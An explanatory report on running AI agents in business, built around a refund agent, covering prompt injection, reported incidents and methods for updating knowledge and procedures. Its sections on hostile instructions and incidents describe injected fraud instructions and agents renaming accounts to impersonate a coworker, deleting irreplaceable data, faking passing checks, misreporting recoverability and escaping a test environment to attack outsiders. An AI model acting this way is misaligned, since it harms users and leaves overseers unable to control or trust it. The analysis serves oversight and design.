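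Suppose the agent treats "left with a neighbour" as proof that the customer received the parcel. A new employee might make this mistake a few times before a colleague corrected her, but the agent makes it in every such case from the first day. If 3% of 1,000 daily complaints involve a neighbour, the retailer wrongly refuses 30 customers a day, or 900 a month.

Consistency also makes the fault easier to repair. The retailer can change one instruction, search its records for the word "neighbour" and reopen every case it finds. If ten employees had each misread the policy differently, their mistakes would be harder to correct. But somebody has to discover the fault first, which is less likely with wrong refusals than with wrong payments.

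Many permitted actions can also add up to an exposure nobody meant to approve, Chandra warns in *As AI gains autonomy, enterprises must retain authority*. A limit of $100 per refund, for instance, doesn't stop an agent from paying 500 claims of $95 in one night.

### Hostile instructions

The refund agent has to read what strangers send it, and some of them will be fraudsters. The retailer's policy and the customer's complaint both reach the model as text, and the model may treat a sentence in the complaint as an instruction. A fraudster could write that a manager has already approved a $900 refund to a new bank account, or hide the same message in tiny white letters on a receipt. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection.

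The damage an agent can do depends on what it can access. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes how a "hijacked" agent might leak confidential data, which the attacker then uses to find more victims. An agent connected to a bank account could empty it. ShellBench also included phishing messages among its e-mails and receipts, and agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of attempts. That figure includes ordinary mistakes as well as failures caused by attacks, so it doesn't show how often hostile instructions succeed.

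An attacker can try hundreds of wordings of a fraudulent instruction on an agent at almost no cost, then use the one that works until the retailer notices. Fraudsters also talk tired employees into refunds, and some employees may take part in the fraud, but deceiving hundreds of employees takes hundreds of conversations, and one of them may warn the rest. Developers train models to ignore fraudulent instructions, and the retailer can make a successful attack much less profitable, for example with a payment tool that returns money only to the card the customer paid with.

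### Actions outside the task, and goals taken literally

Agents sometimes go beyond their task even when nobody is attacking them. In a simulated software company described by Wang and colleagues, an agent had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. Its administrator login to the company chat let it rename accounts, though nobody had authorised it to do so. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for an answer.

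Rahman and colleagues found more serious examples. One agent ran out of disk space while building a program and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of results from weeks of computation. The test scored the run as a success. Their audit flagged only 65 unsafe actions in 2,518 runs, but 75% of them were irreversible and the task required none of them.

More capable models have not removed the problem. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. It is reassuring that OpenAI found this before release. A refund agent with four tools has far fewer ways to stray than an agent with full use of a computer, but that limit offers little protection if one of the tools can pay any amount to any account.

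An agent can also stay within its task and still harm the business by pursuing its target too literally. Chandra, who runs an AI company, imagines an agent that must keep a factory supplied at the lowest cost. It finds a cheaper vendor, increases the order and speeds up the payment. But the new vendor's parts need an extra quality check and the larger order doesn't fit in the warehouse, so the factory loses money even though the agent has met its target.

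Some agents in Rahman and colleagues' sample met their targets by cheating. They wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or faked a passing check, most often where no automatic check would catch them.

People exploit targets too. A call-centre employee paid by the number of closed cases will learn to close them early, and the remedy for both people and agents is a better target. But experienced employees also know things that nobody wrote down, such as how much the warehouse holds or which customer the company can't risk upsetting. An agent has this information only if someone provides it or lets the agent look it up, so the company has to write down much more before it hands over the work.

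### What happened at four companies

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. The agent could change the program and run commands on the live database. Lemkin had told it to change nothing without his permission. According to his posts on X, it deleted the database anyway, including records on about 1,200 executives, and then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data.

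Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would keep development databases separate from live ones and add a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss. Lemkin's freeze on changes failed because it was only an instruction to the model. Separate databases would have prevented the loss, and so would the planning mode if he had used it during the freeze.

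Klarna, a Swedish payments company, let an AI assistant answer customers and handle refunds and returns. In February 2024, the company said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time employees and that customers were as satisfied with it as with staff. In May 2025, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. The company began recruiting staff so that customers could always reach a person, but the assistant continued to handle most enquiries.

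No single action caused the trouble at Klarna, so a cap on payments would not have helped. A guaranteed way to reach a person and a quality target that counted as much as the cost target probably would have helped. Klarna published no comparison of the assistant's mistakes with those of its staff, so its experience doesn't show that the assistant made more.

The most serious case from 2026 happened in July, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents isolated. METR later investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test scored them, so they were also pursuing a target too literally. An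 environment with no working route to the outside would have prevented the attack. Monitoring did not stop it in time. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July.

Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, in incidents going back to April. Again, the tests were not properly separated from other people's computers. Both companies were testing hacking ability, so these cases provide little evidence about how a refund agent would behave. But they show that even companies that build agents can be wrong about whether their limits work. All four cases became known because they were unusual or embarrassing, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents cause harm.

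### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face argued in February 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. They define such an agent as a system that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance, the highest of their five levels of autonomy. At the first level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the fourth, people decide which tools exist, and the agent chooses which to use, when and how. The refund agent belongs at the fourth level, so their proposed ban would not apply to it.

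Mitchell and colleagues reviewed products, surveys and news reports, and considered how more autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They found that some benefits, such as how much an agent can help, grow with autonomy, but so do the risks to safety, security and privacy. The fifth level of autonomy matters most for security because an agent at that level can write and run new code, which can create security holes its developers didn't foresee. Up to the fourth level, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and prefer "semi-autonomous" systems in which people keep some control.

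The security argument still looks sound, but the claim about benefits now looks weaker. Coding agents write and run their own code every day, and developers who use them produce more. Mitchell and colleagues could answer that most of these agents work within limits and are therefore semi-autonomous. That would preserve the claim but make the ban much narrower than the paper's title suggests. Their analysis also doesn't measure rates of harm, so a company can't use it to estimate how much risk each level of autonomy adds.

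Mitchell and colleagues cite as a warning a 1980 incident in which computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people discovered the error by comparing several warning systems. Defenders of autonomy reply that people make disastrous mistakes too, and that the fair comparison is between an agent's error rate and a person's. Mitchell and colleagues mention the view that AI could offset human error and irrationality, but they answer only that people should always keep some control, which doesn't settle whether people or agents would make fewer mistakes.

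The answer may depend on the length of the task. Zhao cites an analysis by Hamilton (2026) of how success falls as tasks get longer, for people and for models. In the type of curve Hamilton used, the chance of success on a task *c* times as long as the 50% horizon is

2^(−*c*^*κ*)

where a smaller *κ* means a slower decline on long tasks. Hamilton found a *κ* of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. Take a person and an agent who each complete half of all one-hour tasks, and give the agent a *κ* of 0.75. On six-minute tasks the agent succeeds 88% of the time and the person 74%. On four-hour tasks the agent succeeds 14% of the time and the person 31%.

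If that pattern holds in business, an agent could plausibly beat an employee on routine refunds but do worse on a long dispute with a supplier. However, METR's human testers were contractors new to the work, while a retailer's own staff know its policy and customers. The retailer would do better to run its own comparison by having experienced staff judge a random sample of closed cases without knowing whether an agent or an employee decided them.

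Error rates are only part of the comparison between agents and employees. An agent that gets 2% of refunds wrong may be a worse choice than employees who get 3% wrong if its errors include the most expensive cases, or if a fraudster can trigger them at will.

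## How can a company change what a model knows?

Some of the refund agent's mistakes will come from wrong information. Suppose the retailer has let customers return unwanted goods within 30 days, and now cuts the period to 14 days for orders placed from 1 June. Until somebody updates the agent, it will keep paying refunds that the retailer no longer offers. For a few weeks, the old period will also still apply to earlier orders. A customer who ordered a kettle on 28 May can return it 20 days later, but a customer who ordered one on 2 June can't. So the agent needs both periods and the date of the change.

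### Where a fact can sit

A model's stored knowledge consists of the facts held in its weights, the numbers that training sets. A model can complete "The capital of France is" without being given a document because training has adjusted billions of weights to make "Paris" the likely next word. If the retailer's website was part of the training text, the weights may well contain its 30-day refund rule, but nobody can look the rule up there as they would in a database, because no single number holds it.

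The model can also get a fact from the text it receives with a request, such as the retailer's instructions, the customer's e-mail and any documents that software adds. This text doesn't change the model's weights, so the software has to supply the fact again for the next customer.

A company can change a model's weights by training the model further on documents, fine-tuning it on questions and answers, or editing the weights directly. It can also leave the weights unchanged and use retrieval, which finds relevant documents when a request arrives and adds them to the model's input.

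### Continued training on documents

In continued training, the retailer trains the model on plain text, such as the new policy and the staff handbook. The model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word), and the training software adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The model first acquired most of its knowledge this way. Nobody has to write questions or answers. The training run may be short for a small model, but the retailer also has to prepare the text, check that the new version hasn't got worse at something else, and put it into service, so the whole process will probably take more than a day.

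The results are often poor. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), Ovadia, Brief and colleagues tested three models of about 7 billion weights on 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States too recent to be in the models' training data. Continued training on Wikipedia articles about the events raised one model's accuracy from 48% to 50% and another's from 46% to 51%. The third fell from 35% to 22%, slightly worse than guessing among four options. Training on ten paraphrases of each passage helped all three, and accuracy rose with the number of paraphrases, but the best model still reached only 59%. The retailer would therefore need to state its new rule in many different ways, and the model might still get it wrong.

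A model can also learn a fact in one direction only. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When questions kept the order of the training sentence, the model answered 50% correctly if the name came first and 97% if the description did. When questions reversed the order, accuracy was almost zero, and the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Training on thirty paraphrases of each fact didn't help, because they all kept the same order. The failure did not occur when the fact was in the model's input. A refund agent trained on "Kettles have a 14-day refund period" might be able to say how long a customer has to return a kettle, but not which goods have to be returned within 14 days.

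Later work has confirmed this problem and found partial remedies. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model again got almost no reversals right after fine-tuning, but got nearly all of them right when given all the training documents in its input instead. Fine-tuning worked somewhat better when the facts belonged to a larger, consistent body of knowledge, perhaps because other facts supported the reversed one. Lampinen and colleagues then had a model read the documents and write rephrasings, reversals and further conclusions. Adding these to the training data made fine-tuning nearly as accurate as putting the documents in the input, and more accurate in some tests.

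Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, still found accuracy near zero with ordinary training. Hiding parts of a sentence and training the model to restore them raised accuracy to 45% on the invented celebrities for a model with 4 billion weights. This worked only if the training sometimes hid the name that the reversed question would ask for. The model also seemed to store the two directions separately rather than as one fact. If so, a company that corrects one may leave the other unchanged. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) claims to solve the problem by changing only the training data, and reports success even with a one-layer model. A test with a large model and untidy company documents would be useful.

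### Fine-tuning on questions and answers

In supervised fine-tuning, the retailer writes pairs of inputs and desired outputs. One pair might be "I ordered a kettle on 2 June. Can I return it after 20 days?" and "No, the refund period for your order is 14 days." Training changes the weights so that the desired output becomes more likely. Somebody has to write and check the pairs, so supervised fine-tuning usually takes more preparation than continued training.

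The side effects can be serious. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, worked with a Google model called PaLM 2-S. They asked it each question many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced the right answer. Then they fine-tuned it on various mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and the more of them it learned, the worse it did on other questions. A simple formula described its accuracy on those other questions, in per cent:

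accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*

Here *K* is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and *U* is the same for unknown examples. If half the training set is new to the model, learning all of it lowers the model's accuracy by about four points. The loss was much larger when every training example was new. After learning them all, the model correctly answered only 56% of the questions on facts it had previously known well, compared with 98% after equally long training on well-known facts.

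Gekhman and colleagues found that stopping the training early avoided most of the harm, but at that point the model had learned only a few of the new facts. Stopping early is therefore of little use to a retailer that wants to teach the model a new rule.

A better remedy has since appeared. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the damage in newer, small models (1.5 to 8 billion weights). Accuracy on old facts that were not in the training set fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak. They then trained a model briefly on known facts and kept a frozen copy of it. As training continued on a mixture of old and new facts, the software minimised

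total loss = task loss + *λ* × distance from the frozen copy

The first term penalises wrong answers to the training questions. The second penalises the model when the probabilities it gives to possible next words differ from the copy's, and *λ* sets the weight of this penalty. Accuracy on the old facts now fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before.

Kaplan and colleagues also looked for the cause by training models on facts about things that don't exist. After a model learned that "Bergadena", an invented place, was in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had random codes for names, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. New facts therefore seem to damage the old facts they resemble. This could be a problem for the retailer, whose refund period closely resembles its delivery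 times, warranty terms and exchange period, though nobody has tested that case. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts, so "14 days" might turn up in a reply about a two-year warranty.

### Editing the weights directly

Weight editing aims to change one fact without further training. An engineer specifies the subject, the relation and the new value (kettle, refund period, 14 days). A method such as ROME then calculates a small change to the weights in one part of the model, chosen to make the new value the likely answer. The calculation can be quick, but it needs direct access to the weights, so a retailer that rents a closed model from a provider can't do it.

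The main weakness of editing a fact in a model is that the edit often doesn't update other facts that depend on it. If the refund period changes to 14 days, so do the last return date for every new order and the answer to "Can I still return this after three weeks?" Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a test for such consequences in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. For example, after editing which team the footballer Lionel Messi plays for, they checked whether the model's answer about his league also changed. They counted only edits that had succeeded on the fact itself, and only questions whose supporting facts the model already had. Even so, the editing methods' average scores ranged from 38% to 66%.

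Stating the new fact in the input did better. On LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights, it beat ROME by an average of 29 points. Its failures were also easier to handle. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of each method on LLaMA. When the new fact was in the input, the model declined to answer in 71% of its failures and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer in 18%. After ROME edits, the figures were 45% and 34.5%. A refund agent that declines to answer can pass the case to an employee, but a wrong answer may go straight to the customer.

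More recent studies are, if anything, less favourable to editing. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested methods under more realistic conditions and found that they failed badly over many successive edits, which any retailer that changes its prices and policies would have to make. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) added negative questions. A model that had really learned that the period is 14 days shouldn't answer "14 days" when asked what the period is not. The study concludes that most of the apparent gains came from shortcuts that push the model towards the new words whatever the question means.

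### Retrieval

With retrieval, the retailer changes a file. Software has already split the company's documents into passages and turned each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a complaint arrives, the software turns it into numbers the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are most similar, and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. After the retailer replaces the old policy file and the software processes the new one, the next request can use it, so a correction can take minutes.

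A short rule may not need a search. The retailer can put both refund periods and the 1 June date in the agent's standing instructions, which go to the model with every case. Retrieval becomes necessary when a company has thousands of pages and can't include them all. Long inputs can also interfere with a model's answers, so Lampinen and colleagues gave the model only an eighth of their largest document sets at a time.

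In the test by Ovadia and colleagues, retrieval worked far better than continued training. Retrieval raised the scores of the two stronger models from 48% and 46% to about 88%, and the score of the weakest from 35% to 59%. Combining retrieval with continued training gave lower scores than retrieval alone. The test favoured retrieval because each question came from one passage in the collection being searched. The models are also old and small by current standards.

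*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) used harder questions that each require several facts. ("RAG", short for retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual technical term for this use of retrieval.) The researchers tested three models on more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions about events of 2024, which happened after the models' training data ended. They wrote the questions with the help of two other models. A random guess would be right 25% of the time.

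| Model | Unchanged | Continued training | Retrieval | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama2-7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama2-7B-Instruct | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

The ranking was the same on an older set of science questions. Continued training again helped little, and retrieval helped a lot. Surprisingly, supervised fine-tuning came first, but there are good reasons not to treat this as proof that it is the best way to teach a model new facts.

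The training and test questions came from the same short passages, so the fine-tuned models had often practised on questions about the events in the test. They also had an added component that could only pick one of the four options, while the models with retrieval chose an answer after seeing three examples. Yang and colleagues adjusted only the models' attention layers, which relate the words of a text to each other. When Kaplan and colleagues restricted training to those layers, their model learned only 1% of the new facts. The two set-ups differ, but this suggests that some of the gain came from learning what correct options tend to look like. Yang and colleagues say that supervised fine-tuning can mix knowledge with task-specific patterns. A refund agent has to write replies and choose tools, so a gain in picking from four options may not carry over to its work.

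Newer models trained to reason at length still benefit from having facts in the input. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, found that recalling the right knowledge from the weights was a major bottleneck on science problems. Ordinary models given the relevant facts could outperform their reasoning-trained versions by 10% or more, and the reasoning models also improved when given such facts. But the researchers supplied the facts directly, so this doesn't show how often a search would have found them.

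### The case against relying on retrieval

The search can miss what the agent needs. A customer may write "I changed my mind about the kettle" when the relevant policy is headed "Return of non-defective merchandise". Similarity search is meant to match passages that use different words, but it doesn't always succeed. The risk grows when a case needs several documents. If the search finds each of two necessary passages 90% of the time, independently, it finds both only 81% of the time. The agent may then apply the one rule it has received without any sign that another is missing.

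Giving a model more passages does not always improve its answers, because irrelevant ones can distract it. Ovadia and colleagues tried between one and five passages per question and found no number that worked best across subjects and models. On one set of chemistry questions, a model scored 39% with one passage and 47% with five. On another set, a different model did worse with three passages than with one. They call this instability a practical drawback of retrieval. A company can deal with it only by testing on its own documents.

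Documents can also contradict each other. After 1 June, the retailer's files might contain two refund policies that differ only in the number of days. Both are about equally similar to any complaint, so the search can't reliably choose between them. The retailer shouldn't delete the old policy, because it still applies to the customer who ordered on 28 May. It would be better to label each policy with the order dates it covers and have ordinary code select the right one. Someone also needs to find forgotten copies, such as a help page from 2023 or a template letter that still promises 30 days, because the agent is as likely to quote an outdated file as a current one.

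Retrieval also leaves the old fact in the weights. If the search returns nothing useful, the model may use the 30-day figure it learned in training. The retailer can instruct the model to hand the case to an employee when its input contains no policy. This should help, but only if the model follows the instruction.

Some jobs do call for further training. Andrew Ng's letter *When to Fine-Tune — and When Not To* gives the example of a customer-service agent that handles refunds. If careful instructions get it to make the right software request 95% of the time and the company needs 99%, fine-tuning on past conversations may close the gap. Ng also recommends fine-tuning for judgements that are hard to put into rules, a particular style of writing, and making a small, cheap model do the work of a large one on a narrow task. Most of these uses improve how the agent works more than what it knows.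 Ng finds retrieval much simpler for adding a new body of knowledge, and he estimates, from experience rather than measurement, that about 75% of the teams he sees using fine-tuning could get good results without it.

The evidence is less clear for specialist fields. Ovadia and colleagues tested combining continued training with retrieval on several academic subjects. One model scored 52% on astronomy questions with the combination, against 47% with retrieval alone, but it did worse with the combination on biology. A company in a technical field might therefore gain from doing both, but it would have to test this for each subject.

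### What each method means for control

For a company accountable for an agent's decisions, it matters whether the agent's answers are accurate, and also whether staff can trace an answer to its source, correct it, delete it and limit who sees it.

| Method | See the source of an answer | Correct it the same day | Delete it | Restrict who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued training or supervised fine-tuning | No | Unlikely | Retrain from an earlier version without it | Only by restricting access to the model |
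| Weight editing | Staff can record the edit but can't trace an answer to it | Possible for a single fact | Uncertain, since traces may remain | Only by restricting access to the model |
| Retrieval | Yes, if the software logs the passages | Yes | Yes, from the files, though not from the weights | Yes, if the search checks permissions |

The log records which passages the model received, though not whether it used them. An employee reviewing a wrongly refused refund can still see whether the agent received the wrong policy or misapplied the right one, but if the retailer has trained the policy into the weights, she sees only the answer.

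Deletion and access control matter most for confidential material. Suppose the retailer fine-tunes its agent on old complaints, some of which contain customers' addresses or staff notes about suspected fraud. Every customer who writes to the agent then gets replies from a model trained on those notes. *FineTuneBench* (2024), a test of commercial fine-tuning services, cites earlier work on the risk that fine-tuned models repeat private information. With retrieval, code can exclude the fraud notes from the search whenever the reply will go to a customer. This protection depends on the files having the right permissions, which many companies have never had to set carefully.

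Fast correction is also risky, because anyone who can edit the policy file can change what the agent pays out, starting with the next case. An employee who types "140 days" by mistake could cost the retailer a lot of money by evening. It would be sensible for the retailer to require a second person to approve changes to the file, as it might for a large payment.

For a rule this simple, the retailer shouldn't rely on the model's knowledge. As with the $100 limit, the payment tool can enforce the refund period, by rejecting refunds for unwanted goods after the period ends. The agent might still tell a customer the wrong period, but it couldn't pay her a late refund by mistake. The retailer then has to remember to change the number in two places.

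## How can a company improve the way an agent works through a task?

An agent that has the correct information can still make a mistake by doing the steps of a task in the wrong order. Suppose the retailer's policy allows one refund per order, and the refund agent has that policy in its input. A customer who got $40 back for a cracked kettle in March writes again in April about the same kettle. The agent reads the complaint, pays another $40, and only then opens the refund history and finds the March payment. It would have answered correctly if an employee had asked whether one order can have two refunds.

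### Missing fact or faulty procedure?

An engineer can tell whether an agent lacked information or followed a faulty procedure by adding the missing fact to its input and rerunning the failed case. If the agent now succeeds, the retailer can update the agent's data with the missing information. If it still fails, the procedure is at fault.

The engineer has to think about which fact to add. The retailer should supply the one-refund rule, but the agent already has it, so repeating it won't help. The agent should find the March payment itself. If the engineer pastes "this order had a refund on 3 March" into the input, the agent will probably refuse to pay. That would mean the agent can use the fact but doesn't look for it in time, which is still a procedural fault. It wouldn't mean the retailer should paste the refund history into every case.

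Each version needs several runs because a model's output varies. If the agent pays wrongly in 12 runs out of 20 without the extra fact and 11 out of 20 with it, the missing fact is not the problem. A drop from 12 to 5 would suggest that the missing fact is one problem and that there is another.

The most dependable fix for a rule this exact is to have ordinary code in the payment tool look up the order and reject a second refund. Code helps less with procedures that need judgement, such as investigating a parcel that the courier says it delivered but the customer says never came. For those, the retailer can write the procedure down, have software revise the agent's instructions, or train the model on the task.

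### Written skills

A skill is a written procedure that an agent reads before or during a task, without any change to the model's weights. It is usually a folder with a file of instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or reference documents. The agent first sees a short description of each skill and opens the full file when a task seems to match.

A refund skill might tell the agent to find the order, search the refund history for that order number, and pass the case to an employee if there is an earlier refund. If there is none, the agent pays the refund and confirms that the payment appears in the history. An employee who handles refunds could write this skill in an hour.

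*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help on 87 tasks in eight fields, most of which would take a specialist more than an hour. It tested 18 configurations, each a model combined with the software that connects it to files and tools. Each configuration tried every task three times with skills and three times without, and test code judged the results. Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 configurations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

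An ordinary skill will probably help a company's agent less than the skills in the study did, because each task came with skills chosen to suit it, and reviewers had rejected proposed tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. The study also didn't compare the skills with irrelevant text of the same length, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the procedures themselves.

On 13 of the 87 tasks, skills made the agents perform worse, by up to 7.4 points. Li and colleagues compared runs with and without the skills and found that some skills prescribed a needlessly complex method, some replaced a better method the agent would have used without them, and some directed the agent to software it couldn't debug. In each case the skill gave one "correct" method without explaining when to use something simpler. A refund skill would have the same problem if it required a photograph,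 courier records and a second opinion for every claim, even for a $4 spoon.

Skills of standard length added 21.5 points, but the most comprehensive ones added only 0.7. A retailer that turns its whole staff handbook into a skill may therefore gain very little.

In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied why skills work. They used a model to write skills from records of agents' earlier runs, then compared runs with and without those skills. A model acting as judge classified 65.7% of the skills as having worked mainly by giving the agent a usable procedure, such as an order of steps or a list of checks. It classified only 4.5% as having worked by supplying knowledge the agent lacked.

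That supports treating procedure and knowledge as separate problems, though the ratio probably exaggerates the difference. Skills written from an agent's own runs are unlikely to contain many facts that are new to it, but a retailer's skill might include its courier's status codes, which no public model has seen. In SkillsBench, the skills behind the ten largest gains often contained details that are arguably facts, such as where to find the right data or which file format the result needed.

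In Jiang and colleagues' study, agents succeeded 61.9% of the time with a skill and 59.1% without one. This small average benefit combines results for skills written from good records and from bad ones, which had opposite effects.

| Agent and test | No skill | Skill from five successful runs | Skill from five failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Terminal-Bench 2 | 59% | 75% | 52% |
| Codex, SkillsBench | 51% | 73% | 45% |
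| Codex, Terminal-Bench-Pro | 54% | 75% | 43% |
| Gemini CLI, Terminal-Bench 2 | 50% | 79% | 48% |
| Gemini CLI, SkillsBench | 48% | 74% | 41% |
| Gemini CLI, Terminal-Bench-Pro | 56% | 67% | 46% |

Codex and Gemini CLI are agents from OpenAI and Google, and the two Terminal-Bench tests consist of command-line tasks. Jiang and colleagues appear to have tested the skills on the same tasks as the earlier runs, which would inflate the results in the middle column. Even so, a company that writes skills from its records should first find out which recorded cases ended well.

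Skills were best at preventing routine mistakes. Failures to set up the working environment fell from 5.3% of runs to 0.2%, and results in the wrong format fell from 7.4% to 3.2%. Logic errors barely changed, falling from 8.3% to 7.4%. A skill should therefore help more with a forgotten history check than with a poor judgement about whether a photograph shows transport damage.

The agent also has to follow the skill. In 10.0% of runs with a skill, it ignored or misapplied the guidance. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026) scored how closely different models followed the instructions in their skills. The best model scored 88 out of 100, while several cheaper ones scored between 57 and 60. A retailer that moves its refund agent to a cheaper model could lose some of the benefit of its skills, even if the skills stay the same.

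### Revising instructions from past attempts

Software can also rewrite an agent's instructions. In *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the software starts with simple instructions and runs the system on a few practice cases. It saves the model's reasoning, its tool calls and any comments from the person or program that marked the result. A model reads these records, identifies the instruction that caused the problem and writes a new version. If the new version scores better on the same cases, the software tests it on a larger set, stores it and records which version it came from.

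GEPA chooses which version to build on from those that did best on at least one case, so instructions that are mediocre overall but unusually good on missing parcels can still contribute to later versions. In one test, the instructions started as a one-line request for a search query and grew to about a page. The final version included advice to search for what the first search had missed instead of rephrasing the question.

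Across six tasks with a small model, GEPA beat a common form of reinforcement learning by 6% on average and used up to 35 times fewer attempts. The tasks included mathematics and answering questions from several documents, so they don't show how well the method works for an agent that moves money.

Repeated rewriting can also destroy good instructions. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe an agent whose notes a model rewrote in full after every task. After 60 steps, the notes held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it reached without notes.

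Their own method, called ACE, avoids full rewrites by dividing the work into three stages:

1. Generate. The agent attempts a task and marks which of its existing notes helped or misled it.
2. Reflect. A model studies the attempt and its result, and draws lessons from them.
3. Curate. A model turns the lessons into short, separate entries, and ordinary code adds them to the list.

Each entry has its own number and a count of how often it helped or did harm. If the refund agent's list gained the entry "Search the refund history before using the payment tool", an employee could see exactly what was new.

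On AppWorld, a test with simulated everyday apps, ACE raised an agent's average score from 42.4 to 59.4, while GEPA raised it to 46.4. ACE still reached 57.2 without being given the correct answers, because it could learn from whether the agent's code ran. But on a financial labelling task, where the agent had no such signal and updated its notes as it went, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%.

A refund agent is closer to the financial case, because its payment tool doesn't show when a refund was wrong. Unless somebody marks the second payment as a mistake, the reflect stage may rate early payment as a good way to close cases.

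In *RIZZ*, Goel, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by scoring each result before it can change the agent's memory. They also keep separate notes for different kinds of task. In a simulated retail customer-service test, the agent succeeded in 35.7% of cases with no memory, 38.3% with ACE and 41.7% with RIZZ. On another test, ACE's notes outgrew the model's input limit and its score fell sharply. Goel and colleagues designed RIZZ, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Their tests also included a way to score every result, whereas a retailer knows the right outcome only for cases somebody has reviewed.

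### Reinforcement learning on the task

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. The model attempts a task several times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. In a common version, which Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, also use, the software compares each attempt with the average for the same task:

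advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Suppose the agent tries the double-refund case eight times in a simulated shop. In three attempts it checks the history first and gets a reward of 1. In the other five it issues the refund first and gets 0. The average reward is 0.375, so the careful attempts have an advantage of +0.625 and the careless ones −0.375. Training raises the probability of the steps in the careful attempts and lowers it for those in the careless ones. After enough cases, the model may check the history first even when its instructions don't mention doing so.

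To train the agent, the retailer would need access to the model's weights, a simulated shop where mistakes do no harm, and a checker it trusts. A checker that rewards closed cases would train the agent to make payments just to close them. According to Agrawal and colleagues, recent projects of this kind have used up to hundreds of thousands of attempts, so a retailer whose agent gets one step wrong should almost certainly try a skill first.

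If all eight attempts fail, the average and every advantage are 0, so the model learns nothing from the case. This raises the question of whether reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities or only make existing ones more reliable.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and problems with images. They let each model try a problem *k* times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. For a model that solves a problem with probability *p* per attempt, the chance of at least one success is

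1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

For example, a model might solve each of two problems 5% of the time before training. Training might then raise its success rate on the first to 90% but lower it on the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the trained model would average 45% and the original 5%. With 128 attempts per problem, the original would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would still solve only the first.

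Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one set. The original model had solved 25 of these problems, 24 of them with at least one valid line of reasoning. They conclude that current training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and can make it lose some others. In their tests, a model could gain new ways of reasoning by learning from a stronger model's solutions.

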